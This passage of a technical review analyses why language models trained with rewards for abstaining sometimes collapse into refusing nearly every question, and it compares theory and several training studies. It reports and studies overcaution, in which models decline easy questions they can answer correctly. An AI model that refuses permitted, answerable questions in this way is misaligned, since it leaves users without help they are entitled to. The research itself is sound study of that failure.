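Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a lasting collapse. The simulations by Che and colleagues use the same two kinds of question, which the model answers correctly 90 and 20 percent of the time, so answering everything loses points on average for any penalty λ above 1.22. Yet at penalties up to 3.5, the simulated policy was answering some questions by time 10 in simulation units. It went long periods without answering any only at penalties of about 4 and above.

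A real training run supports the same caution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions about often obscure subjects, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Even among the 37 percent of answers the original model was most confident in, more than half were wrong, so answering everything would have produced a negative total score. The trained model still answered 20 percent of the questions and got 71 percent of those right, so it had become selective rather than abstaining on everything. Its readout must have separated the questions fast enough to keep abstention from spreading to all of them.

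### Why the reward rises as the answers disappear

Where the collapse does happen, the theory predicts its course. Let L be the average loss per question, meaning the mean training reward with its sign reversed. With one gate for all questions, L equals σ(v) times the average loss per answer, and following the force on the gate without the anchor gives

dL/dt = −(1 − σ(v))²·L²

Training time t is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Once answers are rare, the first factor is close to 1 and the solution is L ≈ 1/t. Halving the answer rate halves the loss, but also halves the gradient that reduces the answer rate further. Each halving therefore takes twice as long as the one before.

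The result does not depend on the penalty λ. A harsher penalty lowers the expected reward for each answer but also makes the model stop answering sooner, and the two effects cancel.

With the full readout, Che and colleagues prove only that L lies between c₁/(t·log²t) and c₂/t, for constants c₁ and c₂, until the policy approaches the point where it begins to recover. The proof needs several assumptions about the run, all of which can be checked from logged quantities. One is that the anchor offsets no more than half of the progress on the reward; in the simulations it offset at most 0.8 percent. The simulated mean reward was −0.0071 at time 100 and −0.0005 at time 1,000, and changing β a hundredfold left the curve almost unchanged.

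The reward can also approach its limit like 1/t when training succeeds. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that plain policy-gradient training approaches the best possible policy at that rate when every situation has its own parameters. The collapsing model's reward follows a curve of the same shape but approaches 0, although the best policy in the example would earn 0.225.

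### Escape is possible but late

The silent state is temporary because σ'(v) never reaches exactly zero. When answers are rare, the answer rate on a question is close to e^(c₀)·e^(c₄·φ). Training gradually adjusts c₄ so that a growing share of the few remaining answers are to questions the model gets right. Eventually those answers earn a positive reward on average, and the common bias c₀ starts to rise. In the main simulation, the mean reward became positive at about time 11,500.

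The wait is long because c₄ grows only with the logarithm of time. Since φ stays between 0 and 1, the readout can make one question at most e^|c₄| times as likely to be answered as another, so the time needed grows exponentially with the separation required. A deployed model may recover even later, because developers often use greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely option. With greedy decoding, the model abstains on every question until some gate rises above zero, which happened between times 30,000 and 50,000.

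These times depend heavily on the confidence signal. Che and colleagues report that at λ = 4.5, the greedy model began answering again at about time 33,000 when the signal was of medium quality, but not within 10 million when it was weaker or stronger. This irregular pattern means the theory can't predict when a real run would recover. Replacing the bounded signal with an unbounded one let the policy escape by about time 10,000 and reach the best possible reward. Language models don't fit either case neatly, because they normalize their last internal state before choosing a token, which limits the signal's range, but training can also change the weights that produce that state.

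*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a related kind of plateau in reinforcement learning. A learner's behaviour determines the data it learns from, and when its skills share parameters, progress on one can slow progress on another. The abstaining model is an extreme case because it gets no data from a question it doesn't answer.

### Reversing the anchor

The divergence is not symmetric, and averaging over the reference model's outputs instead gives KL(π_ref‖π). Che and colleagues call this the reverse KL, but papers on language-model training, including *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), normally use that name for the usual anchor, KL(π‖π_ref), and call this one the forward KL. It penalizes the trained model for no longer giving answers that the reference model gave. If the reference model answered 88 percent of the time, the divergence grows without limit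 as the trained model's answer rate approaches zero. Its slope is σ(v) − σ(v₀), which approaches −0.88 rather than zero.

This anchor would stop the fall in the answer rate, but only at a low level. With the single gate of the example, the rate would settle at about 0.06 percent for β = 0.001, 0.6 percent for β = 0.01 and 3 percent for β = 0.05. That would keep a few answers in the training data, from which the readout could learn, but the model would still abstain almost every time. An entropy bonus, which many developers use to keep a policy varied, does even less. Its gradient also contains the factor σ'(v).

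Reversing the anchor may also hurt ordinary performance. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, a small model trained on mathematics did worse with the reversed anchor, probably because it kept the outputs more varied than was useful. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), reversing a different penalty, one that limits how far each update moves from the policy that produced the samples, made learning steadier but lowered final performance. Neither experiment rewarded abstention, so the benefit that might justify the worse performance is still untested.

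### Every penalty becomes a penalty of 1

So far the training has been plain policy gradient, and subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the conclusions. Dividing by the standard deviation does. It moves the answering threshold to 0.5 in a group of eight with seven abstentions, as explained earlier, and the same happens at any group size G once answers are so rare that a group contains at most one. If that answer earns r and the other G − 1 outputs abstain and earn 0, the mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|·√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

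(r − r/G) / (|r|·√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

The sign depends on whether the answer was right, and the size of r cancels out. The average over right and wrong answers is (2p − 1)·√(G − 1), which is positive whenever p exceeds one half, so training proceeds as if λ were 1.

At λ = 4.5 the break-even probability is 0.82, so the model learns to answer questions with a success probability between 0.50 and 0.82, even though it should abstain under the designer's rule. Answering a question with a 70 percent chance of success loses 0.65 points on average, but the update still makes answering more likely. Che and colleagues point out that this produces the hallucinations the penalty was meant to prevent.

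When answers are common, the penalty regains some of its effect and pushes the model back towards abstaining on the 70 percent question. If that question has its own gate, the two tendencies balance at a stable answer rate. Summing over all possible groups of eight at λ = 4.5 gives a stable rate of about 70 percent, although the model should never answer this question. The stable rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/G as the group size G grows, so the group size, which developers usually choose for reasons of cost and stability, also determines how often the model answers.

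The division should also make a model collapse into abstention sooner under GRPO, because while the answer rate is low but still well above 1/G, the loss falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t. With the division, harsher penalties add little. For a question with a 30 percent chance of success, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the push towards abstention 87 times stronger without the division, but only about twice as strong with it.

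Zhang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained separate models with different rewards for abstaining, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the models answered almost everything. When it earned −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases made little difference. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 moves the break-even probability from 0.25 to 0.75, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points over that range in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 52 percent of questions at −0.5 and 47 percent at +0.5.

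The experiment used GRPO with groups of five, so the result is consistent with a method that largely ignores the size of the penalty. But it doesn't show that the rare-answer limit is the reason, because the abstention reward also cancels in any group without a right answer, whatever the group's size (see the previous section).

The division distorts confidence in other settings too. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes. GRPO made them overconfident, but removing the division made the updates approximately unbiased and the predictions calibrated. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with a small additional reward for predictions, and whether training collapsed depended only on the division.

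### Discarding identical groups

At an answer rate of 0.1 percent, 99.2 percent of groups of eight contain only abstentions and so provide no training signal. Groups with equal rewards are common even without an abstain option. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Because such groups provide no training signal, a training method called DAPO discards them and samples new ones until every group in the batch has differing rewards.

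It sounds like a natural way to revive a silent model, but Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average push per sampled output unchanged. The discarded groups contributed nothing, so

average update = (share of groups kept) × (average update from the kept groups)

When the filter keeps 0.8 percent of groups, each step moves the model 125 times as far in the same direction and needs 125 times as many samples. On a question with a 20 percent chance of success, the rare groups that contain an answer mostly contain a wrong one, and the filter includes more of these groups in each step. This speeds up the collapse from a power law to an exponential in the number of steps, but the curves with and without the filter coincide when plotted against the number of sampled outputs.

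The filter weakens any anchor, because the anchor acts once per step and training with the filter takes fewer steps for the same number of samples. DAPO as published has no anchor. In practice, developers also cap resampling, so training would stall once too few groups contained an answer to fill a batch.

The proof covers only filters that remove groups with no training signal. Removing groups that do carry a signal can change the outcome. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, skipping groups in which every attempt had failed only partly rescued the agents. Those groups carried a signal because the small extra reward still varied within them, and dividing by the standard deviation had magnified that variation.

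### What the proofs don't cover

The main theorem describes a four-parameter readout attached to a model whose answers never change. Che and colleagues extend it to policies that generate whole sequences, as long as answers and refusals have separate parameters. The extension adds a term to the force on the gate. If the answer text has drifted further from the reference model than the refusal text, the anchor itself pushes the model towards abstaining, because a model that abstains no longer shows the drift. This effect was negligible in their simulation.

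If the model's answers improve during training, accuracy could overtake the break-even probability before the model stops answering. The theory gives an inequality, checkable from a run's logs, under which the collapse into abstention comes first. In a simulation where accuracy could rise, it had gained only 0.005 of the 0.27 it needed by the time the mean reward crossed zero, because a model that rarely answers has few answers to learn from. In Bottman and Oblomkov's milder run, accuracy passed the break-even probability first, but it had to rise only from 0.70 to 0.75.

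The theorem remains unproved for ordinary language models, which use the same weights to write answers and refusals. In these models, training that changes the answers also changes the refusals. Once nearly every output is a refusal, the anchor pulls the wording of refusals back towards the reference model at full strength, because this pull is not multiplied by σ'(v). Nobody has shown whether that pull, acting on shared weights, would also make the model answer again. Che and colleagues observed the collapse in language models with fully shared weights, but they restricted the first token to an answer marker or a refusal marker.

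Free-form refusals have no such marked position. Nguyen and colleagues found a close match between the first token and the full response, which suggests that a model replying directly often makes the choice at the start anyway. A single gate at the first token poorly describes a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it abstains. The analysis also leaves out several parts of ordinary GRPO, including the limit on step size and the division by output length.

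## Training runs with a fixed reward for abstaining

Several groups have trained language models with a fixed reward for abstaining. Some models ended up abstaining on every training question. Others, trained with the same reward table, abstained mainly on questions they would probably have got wrong, and a few hardly abstained at all.

### The same reward on hard and easy tasks

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using GRPO with groups of eight responses and abstention rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Some runs used about 17,000 mathematics problems, and others used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux2, a test of general knowledge.

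Llama was poor at the mathematics before training, with an average F1 of 19.11 on five test sets. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy when answered, so it drops sharply when a model answers very little. With the fixed reward for "uncertain" (r_u) at 0.5 or 0.8, Llama's share of "uncertain" outputs rose to 100 percent during training. Its average F1 fell to 13.31 with r_u = 0.2, 9.01 with 0.5 and 4.25 with 0.8.

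The trained models still answered some test questions, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to differences between the training and test problems. Their published scores are enough to work out how often Llama abstained on MATH500, the mathematics test it did best on:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Right, when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with permission to abstain | 4% | 45% | 47% |
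| r_u = 0.2 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| r_u = 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 58% |
| r_u = 0.8 | 87% | 7% | 57% |

With the two larger rewards, the model lost most of its right answers but scored higher under the reward it was trained on. Its score per question rose from 0.47 to 0.52 with r_u = 0.5 and from 0.49 to 0.77 with r_u = 0.8. With r_u = 0.2, it fell from 0.46 to 0.35. The abstentions in that run replaced about 17 right answers and only 10 wrong ones per hundred questions, although a reward of 0.2 should make abstention a last resort.

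This may be partly because dividing by the standard deviation raises the answering threshold when r_u is low. The training problems were also much harder for Llama than MATH500, and at the start of training all eight answers in a group were often wrong. Llama may have learned to abstain on those problems, where abstaining made sense, and then kept doing so on easier ones. Zeng and colleagues report repeated training runs only for their own method, so each of these figures probably comes from a single run.

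Qwen3-8B averaged 75 percent on the same five tests before training, and its share of "uncertain" outputs stayed near zero during training. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, it got more than half wrong but abstained on only about 3 percent of them, even with r_u = 0.8, the reward that led Llama to stop answering.

Llama behaved differently on the general-knowledge questions. With r_u = 0.2, it never abstained on the tests. With 0.5, it abstained on 17 percent of the MMLU-Redux2 questions, where its accuracy had started at about 68 percent, and on 62 percent of the much harder GPQA questions. Raising the reward to 0.8 barely changed either figure. When Zeng and colleagues switched from GRPO to DAPO and kept the reward at 0.5, abstention fell to 6 percent on MMLU-Redux2 and 49 percent on GPQA.

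A model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining also learned to recognize some unanswerable questions. Zeng and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions from AbstentionBench, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The model abstained on 70 percent of the unanswerable GPQA questions and 83 percent of the unanswerable mathematics questions, but on only 19 percent of medical cases with too little information and 4 percent of moral dilemmas with no clear answer. A model trained with a binary reward did not abstain correctly on any of these questions.

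### Factual questions from memory

In a pilot study, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short factual questions from NaturalQuestions, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 128. Abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. When they later compared batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, accuracy dropped early in every run. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

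The fixed-reward models in their main results abstained heavily but not completely. The last column of this table scores each model by the reward used in training, as points per hundred questions:

| Model on NaturalQuestions | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
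| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |

Gao and colleagues count the two fixed-reward models as failures because they lost right answers, almost half of them in Qwen's case. But Qwen's extra abstentions replaced about 11 right answers and 39 wrong ones per hundred questions, so it would have been right on about 22 percent of the questions it newly abstained on. That is well below the break-even probability of 0.5, so most of this abstention was probably justified.

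The complaint is still reasonable, because training with the binary reward showed that Qwen could have learned to answer 37 percent of the questions correctly. Scores of +1, 0 and −1 understate the loss to a developer who wants a more knowledgeable model.

The run at batch size 64 is a clearer failure. It abstained on everything and earned 0, while another Llama run with the same reward and data earned +23.4.

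Abstention also increased on other subjects. On BioASQ, a biomedical test, Llama's abstention rate rose from 0.3 to 57 percent. Its wrong answers fell from 43.9 to 4.0 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 55.8 to 39.0 percent.

Some of these outputs were only partial abstentions, because Gao and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know". In one response counted this way, the model correctly described a library database as an index of articles, then added that it didn't know the specific type of database.

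### The same settings without a collapse

Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model as Gao and colleagues, with the same reward and KL weight (0.001) and a batch size of 64, but their model did not collapse. Their training questions came from CRAG, a factual benchmark that supplies web pages with each question. They let the model reason step by step for up to 2,048 tokens, while Gao and colleagues allowed no reasoning and only 64 tokens.

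On CRAG with web pages, Llama's right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent, its wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent, and its abstentions rose from 8 to 24 percent. It abstained on 84.5 percent of the questions that almost no method could answer.

During training, abstention became more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one right answer. Wei and colleagues repeated the training with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and none of them collapsed. Qwen2.5-3B abstained most often, on about 46 percent of the questions.

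Whether a run counts as a success depends partly on the measure. On the score that Wei and colleagues use to define success, their models did worse than baselines that Gao and colleagues counted as failures. Wei and colleagues also tested their models on NaturalQuestions without any web pages, where Llama got 43.8 percent right and 30.9 percent wrong, for a score of +12.9. The Llama baseline that Gao and colleagues considered too cautious scored +23.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were −1.6 and +6.8. This isn't a fair comparison of the methods, because Gao and colleagues had trained on NaturalQuestions itself, which probably helped.

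### When the grader rejects right answers

Wei and colleagues normally used a second language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based grader during training, the CRAG model collapsed, abstaining on about 96 percent of questions and getting essentially all of the rest wrong.

They conclude that a good grader matters as much as the reward design. The break-even rule suggests that this is because a grader that rejects correct answers lowers the expected reward for answering, which favors abstaining. For example, one CRAG question asks how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for album of the year. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has never won it, and the model answered 0. The language-model judge accepted this, but a program that compares text would probably reject it.

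If a grader rejects many right answers, the model's chance of being rewarded for an answer can fall below the break-even probability even when it knows the facts. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward. Wei and colleagues didn't measure how often the rule-based grader was wrong, so this explanation is an inference. In its favor, the comparison changed only the grader, not the model, the questions or the reward table.

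For a similar reason, Gao and colleagues used rules only to detect abstentions. A language model graded the other responses, because the reference answers cover few of the valid ways to express an answer.

### Changing the size of the reward

Four groups varied the reward or the penalty and kept everything else the same. Wei and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 or +0.5, with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. On this scale, the break-even probability for an abstention reward r is (1 + r)/2, which gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Llama abstained on 15, 24 and 34 percent of the CRAG questions, respectively.

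The model stayed far from collapse even when the reward for abstaining was 0.75, although it had collapsed on mathematics at 0.5. A large reward for abstaining is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

Wei and colleagues say that a reward of +0.5 for abstaining encourages excessive abstention, and they recommend 0. However, their main score also gives abstentions no credit, which favours the model trained with 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2.

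Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B was right on 48 percent of the questions it answered and Qwen3-4B on 71 percent. The share of abstentions after training was:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
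|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often when the break-even probability was just above its starting accuracy than when it was just below. Qwen's starting accuracy was above all four break-even probabilities, and its abstentions rose gradually as the reward increased. At the highest reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27 to 10 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 65 to 48 percent.

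Jha and colleagues describe the reward as a knob that controls how cautious a model is. That fits Qwen reasonably well, but Granite's behavior changed abruptly rather than gradually. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from 7 to 78 percent is far too large to be sampling error in the test.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the error penalty λ over a much wider range, setting it to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle gave statements by five to seven islanders, and the model had to work out who was a knight and who was a knave. The training used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with no KL anchor.

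With no penalty, the model got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it got 77.5 percent right, abstained on 19.5 percent and got about 3 percent wrong. It declined about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives much lower abstention rates for the smaller penalties than the main text does, so the exact figures during training are uncertain.)

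The run with λ = 10 nearly collapsed but recovered. After about 80 updates, the model was abstaining on roughly 90 percent of puzzles, including most of the easy ones. By update 300, it was again answering about 90 percent of the easy puzzles while still abstaining on more than 95 percent of the hard ones. Che and colleagues' theory predicts that recovery takes a very long time once a model has almost stopped answering. At its worst point, this model was still answering about one time in ten, so it had far more answers to learn from than a fully collapsed model has.

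After training with λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle, which earns 0. Mohamadi and colleagues scored every trained model under every penalty, and the model trained with λ = 10 earned 0.559 per puzzle when each error lost 20 points. The same base model, trained on the same puzzles, could therefore reach a much better policy for λ = 20 than training with λ = 20 produced. This contradicts their interpretation that the model learned that caution maximizes its expected reward.

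### A reward equal to that for a right answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a check against retrieved documents found no false statement in it, and 0 otherwise. An abstention makes no factual claim, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. If only the size of the reward mattered, a model trained this way should always abstain.

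Abstaining on every question would have earned the highest possible reward, but the trained model abstained on only 55.2 percent of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5 percent of the science questions in GPQA.

Part of the reason may be that this reward gives abstentions and right answers the same advantage within any group, and only wrong answers a lower one. In the simplest model of a policy, each update then favors abstentions or right answers, whichever are already more common. Training would mostly reinforce the right answer on questions the model usually gets right, and abstaining on questions where abstentions are more common than right answers. This could produce partial abstention, but the explanation ignores any effect that training on one question has on others through shared parameters, and the reported abstention rates can't confirm it.

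### The habits a model starts with

Training can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. Before Jha and colleagues trained Granite on a set of hard mathematics problems, the model abstained on only 0.03 percent of them. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although it got a third of the problems wrong. Qwen3-8B hardly ever abstained in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, perhaps partly because there were also too few abstentions to reinforce.

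Jha and colleagues tried to solve this with supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They identified the questions that the original model got wrong and trained it to answer those with "I don't know". On the mathematics problems, the result then depended strongly on the reward:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.025 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
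| −0.50 | 0.25 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |
| +0.25 | 0.625 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 98.2% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.25, the model never abstained without the preparatory training but abstained on 81 percent of problems with it. Before any training, it had solved 46 percent of the problems, above the break-even rate of 37.5 percent, so answering every problem would have earned more than abstaining on every problem.

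The supervised training before reinforcement learning probably made the model worse at mathematics as well as quicker to abstain. Even when abstaining scored almost as low as an error, the model solved only about a quarter of the problems. Jha and colleagues think the supervised training included too many "I don't know" examples, and that reinforcement learning couldn't undo the harm.

The same preparation had the opposite effect on the medical questions. With an abstention reward of 0, the prepared model abstained on 7 percent of them, compared with 78 percent for the model without preparation. A different preparation, in which a random 30 percent of the medical training answers were "I don't know", led to 73 percent abstention at the same reward. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model abstains after training, but Jha and colleagues don't explain why identifying the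 model's own mistakes led to so little abstention on the medical questions and so much on mathematics.

### Starting accuracy across the studies

Che and colleagues' theory could reconcile these results. One of its conditions for collapse is that average accuracy is below the break-even probability. Several runs used a break-even probability of exactly 0.5, so their starting accuracies are easy to compare. The table leaves out models that had supervised preparation.

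| Study, model and task | Right when answering, before training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 22% | 100% (training questions) |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 34% | 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 41% | 54% (100% in a run at batch size 64) |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams | 48% | 78% |
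| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with web pages | 53% | 24% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with web pages | 56% | 32% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux2 | 68% | 17% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 71% | 16% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76% | near 0% (training questions) |

Every model that started below 50 percent accuracy abstained on more than half of the questions after training, and every model that started above 50 percent abstained on at most a third, as the theory's condition predicts. But a model that abstained perfectly would show a similar pattern, since it would decline more questions if it knew fewer answers. The table therefore explains heavy abstention better than collapse. Low starting accuracy also can't be sufficient for collapse, because most of the runs that began below 50 percent still answered some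 questions.

The logic puzzles suggest that a model can start below the threshold and avoid collapse if its answers improve enough before abstention becomes common. At first, about 40 percent of the model's responses ran past the length limit, and each of those lost 1.5λ points. Answering every puzzle therefore lost points on average at any λ above 1. Within 100 updates, the model learned to finish almost all of its responses, and only then did abstention become common. With λ at 2 or 5, its answers had apparently improved enough by then to make answering the easier puzzles worthwhile, which Che and colleagues' theory allows for.

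None of these studies changed a model's starting accuracy while keeping its questions, grader and other behavior the same. Zeng and colleagues changed the task, which also changed the format from open answers to multiple choice, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. Jha and colleagues compared two models that differed in size and training as well as accuracy. Wei and colleagues came closest, because their change of grader altered only which answers earned the reward.

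### Batch size and the KL anchor

Gao and colleagues tested batch size directly, and only their smallest batch led to complete collapse. A smaller batch makes each update noisier, so a chance run of questions the model can't answer could push it further towards abstaining. It also means more updates for the same data, since one pass through their 19,200 training questions takes 300 updates at a batch size of 64 but only 75 at 256. The comparison can't separate these effects, and it appears to rest on one run per batch size.

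Wei and colleagues also used a batch size of 64 and saw no collapse, so that batch size is not sufficient to cause one. The two Llama runs have the same base model, reward, batch size, learning rate and KL weight, but differ in the questions, the web pages and the room for reasoning. The web pages and the reasoning could each have raised the model's accuracy above the break-even probability early on, but no experiment has removed them one at a time to find out which mattered.

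The strength of the KL anchor can't explain the difference between those two runs, since both used a weight of 0.001. Mohamadi and colleagues used no anchor, and their models collapsed only at the highest penalty, so models can avoid collapse without one. None of these studies reports a run in which only the anchor's weight changed, so we don't know whether a stronger anchor would have prevented any of the collapses.

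## Experiments that isolate the cause

Most of the training runs described so far differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show why one model collapsed and another didn't. Two studies used more controlled designs. Che and colleagues tested whether the reward on hard questions can stop a model from answering easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov kept the model and the questions fixed, varied the penalty for errors, and looked for the level at which the model stops answering.

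### Hard questions that silence easy ones

Che and colleagues took short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and sorted them by how often the model answered them correctly. Their training mix was 80 percent hard questions, with a success rate of 15 to 35 percent, and 20 percent easy ones, with a success rate of at least 90 percent. The error penalty λ was 4.5, so the break-even probability of a correct answer was 0.82. Answering a question with a 25 percent chance of success loses 3.1 points on average, while answering one with a 95 percent chance gains 0.7. Answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, and the best policy is to answer only the easy questions.

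They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on this mix for 8,000 steps, in three runs with different random seeds. The first token of every output had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, and the refusal marker ended the output. This let them read the exact probability of answering from the model instead of estimating it from samples. The training method compared each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused the result.

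On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. By the end of training it was below 0.00002.

To check whether the model had lost the ability to answer, Che and colleagues took away the option to refuse and sampled 256 answers to each question at several points in training. On average, 94 to 97 percent of these forced answers were right. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the success rate was above the break-even probability at every point tested. The model could still answer these questions and would have earned points by answering them, so its abstentions were not justified.

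To find the source of the pressure to abstain, Che and colleagues then trained a control copy of the model for each run, with the same random choices but with the reward advantages of the hard questions set to zero. The hard questions stayed in the data, and the KL anchor still acted on them. In all three pairs, the copy's median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. The reward on the hard questions must therefore have caused the original model to stop answering the easy ones.

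The control doesn't show how the pressure to refuse spread. Without the reward on the hard questions, nothing pushed the model to refuse, so any theory in which refusals generalize from one question to another predicts the same result. The shared readout in Che and colleagues' theory is one such explanation.

The grader also made mistakes. A manual check of 3,600 graded answers found that it had rejected some correct ones, for example because they used another name for the same thing, but had almost never accepted wrong ones. The model's real success rate on the hard questions was about 30 to 35 percent, while the grader recorded 23 percent. These errors increased the incentive to refuse, but they can't explain the collapse, because answering every question would have lost points even with a perfect grader.

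Once the model had stopped answering, training did almost nothing to reverse the change. At the end of training, Che and colleagues measured the gradient, whose size determines how strongly an update changes the model. The gradient from the reward was exactly 0 in all three runs, compared with 108 in the control. The exact zero is probably an effect of sampling, because when answers are so improbable, a batch contains only refusals, which all earn the same reward. The anchor's gradient on the choice between answering and refusing was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is stronger evidence for the theory that a single vanishing factor weakens both gradients. The theory explains why the model kept refusing, but not why it stopped answering in the first ten steps, when the factor had not yet vanished.

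A larger model recovered, but very late. Che and colleagues ran the same training once on Qwen2.5-7B. At the start, when the model had the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 0.56 to nearly zero within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It rose again between steps 6,300 and 7,900 and ended at 1.0. The mean ended at only 0.65, so the model still refused many of the easy questions. In the matching control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

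The 1.5B models had not recovered after 8,000 steps. There was only one run at 7B, so the difference could be due to size, initial caution or chance.

### The ratio that separates answering from abstaining

Bottman and Oblomkov study a broader class of rewards, in which one kind of output earns a sure payment b and an attempt earns r only if a checker accepts it. Suppose a group has n outputs, of which k take the sure payment, and each of the other n − k succeeds with probability p. The group's expected mean reward is

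[k·b + (n − k)·p·r] / n

Subtracting this mean from the expected reward of each kind of output gives the average advantages:

- sure payment: [(n − k)/n]·(b − p·r)
- attempt: (k/n)·(p·r − b)

One is positive whenever the other is negative, whatever the mix of outputs in the group. Training therefore favours attempts exactly when p·r is larger than b, or

pr/b > 1

For abstention, this is the break-even rule in another form, because pr/b equals the model's success rate divided by the break-even probability. With an abstention reward, r = 1 and b = r_u, so the ratio is p/r_u. With an error penalty, adding λ to every reward gives r = 1 + λ and b = λ, so the ratio is p(1 + λ)/λ.

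Bottman and Oblomkov use the ratio in a new way. They measure p once, as an average over the training questions before training begins, and use it to predict, without fitted constants, whether the whole run will collapse. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also survived, so the ratio is better at identifying safe settings than at predicting collapse.

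### The abstention runs on school mathematics

One of the seven tests used abstention, and the earlier examples of a harsh and a milder penalty on grade-school mathematics come from it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and required its final line to contain a number or "I don't know". With its initial success rate of 70.1 percent, the ratio is exactly 1 at λ = 2.34. They chose penalties on both sides of that value and tested each model on 500 new problems:

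| Error penalty λ | Break-even probability | pr/b at the start | Runs | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

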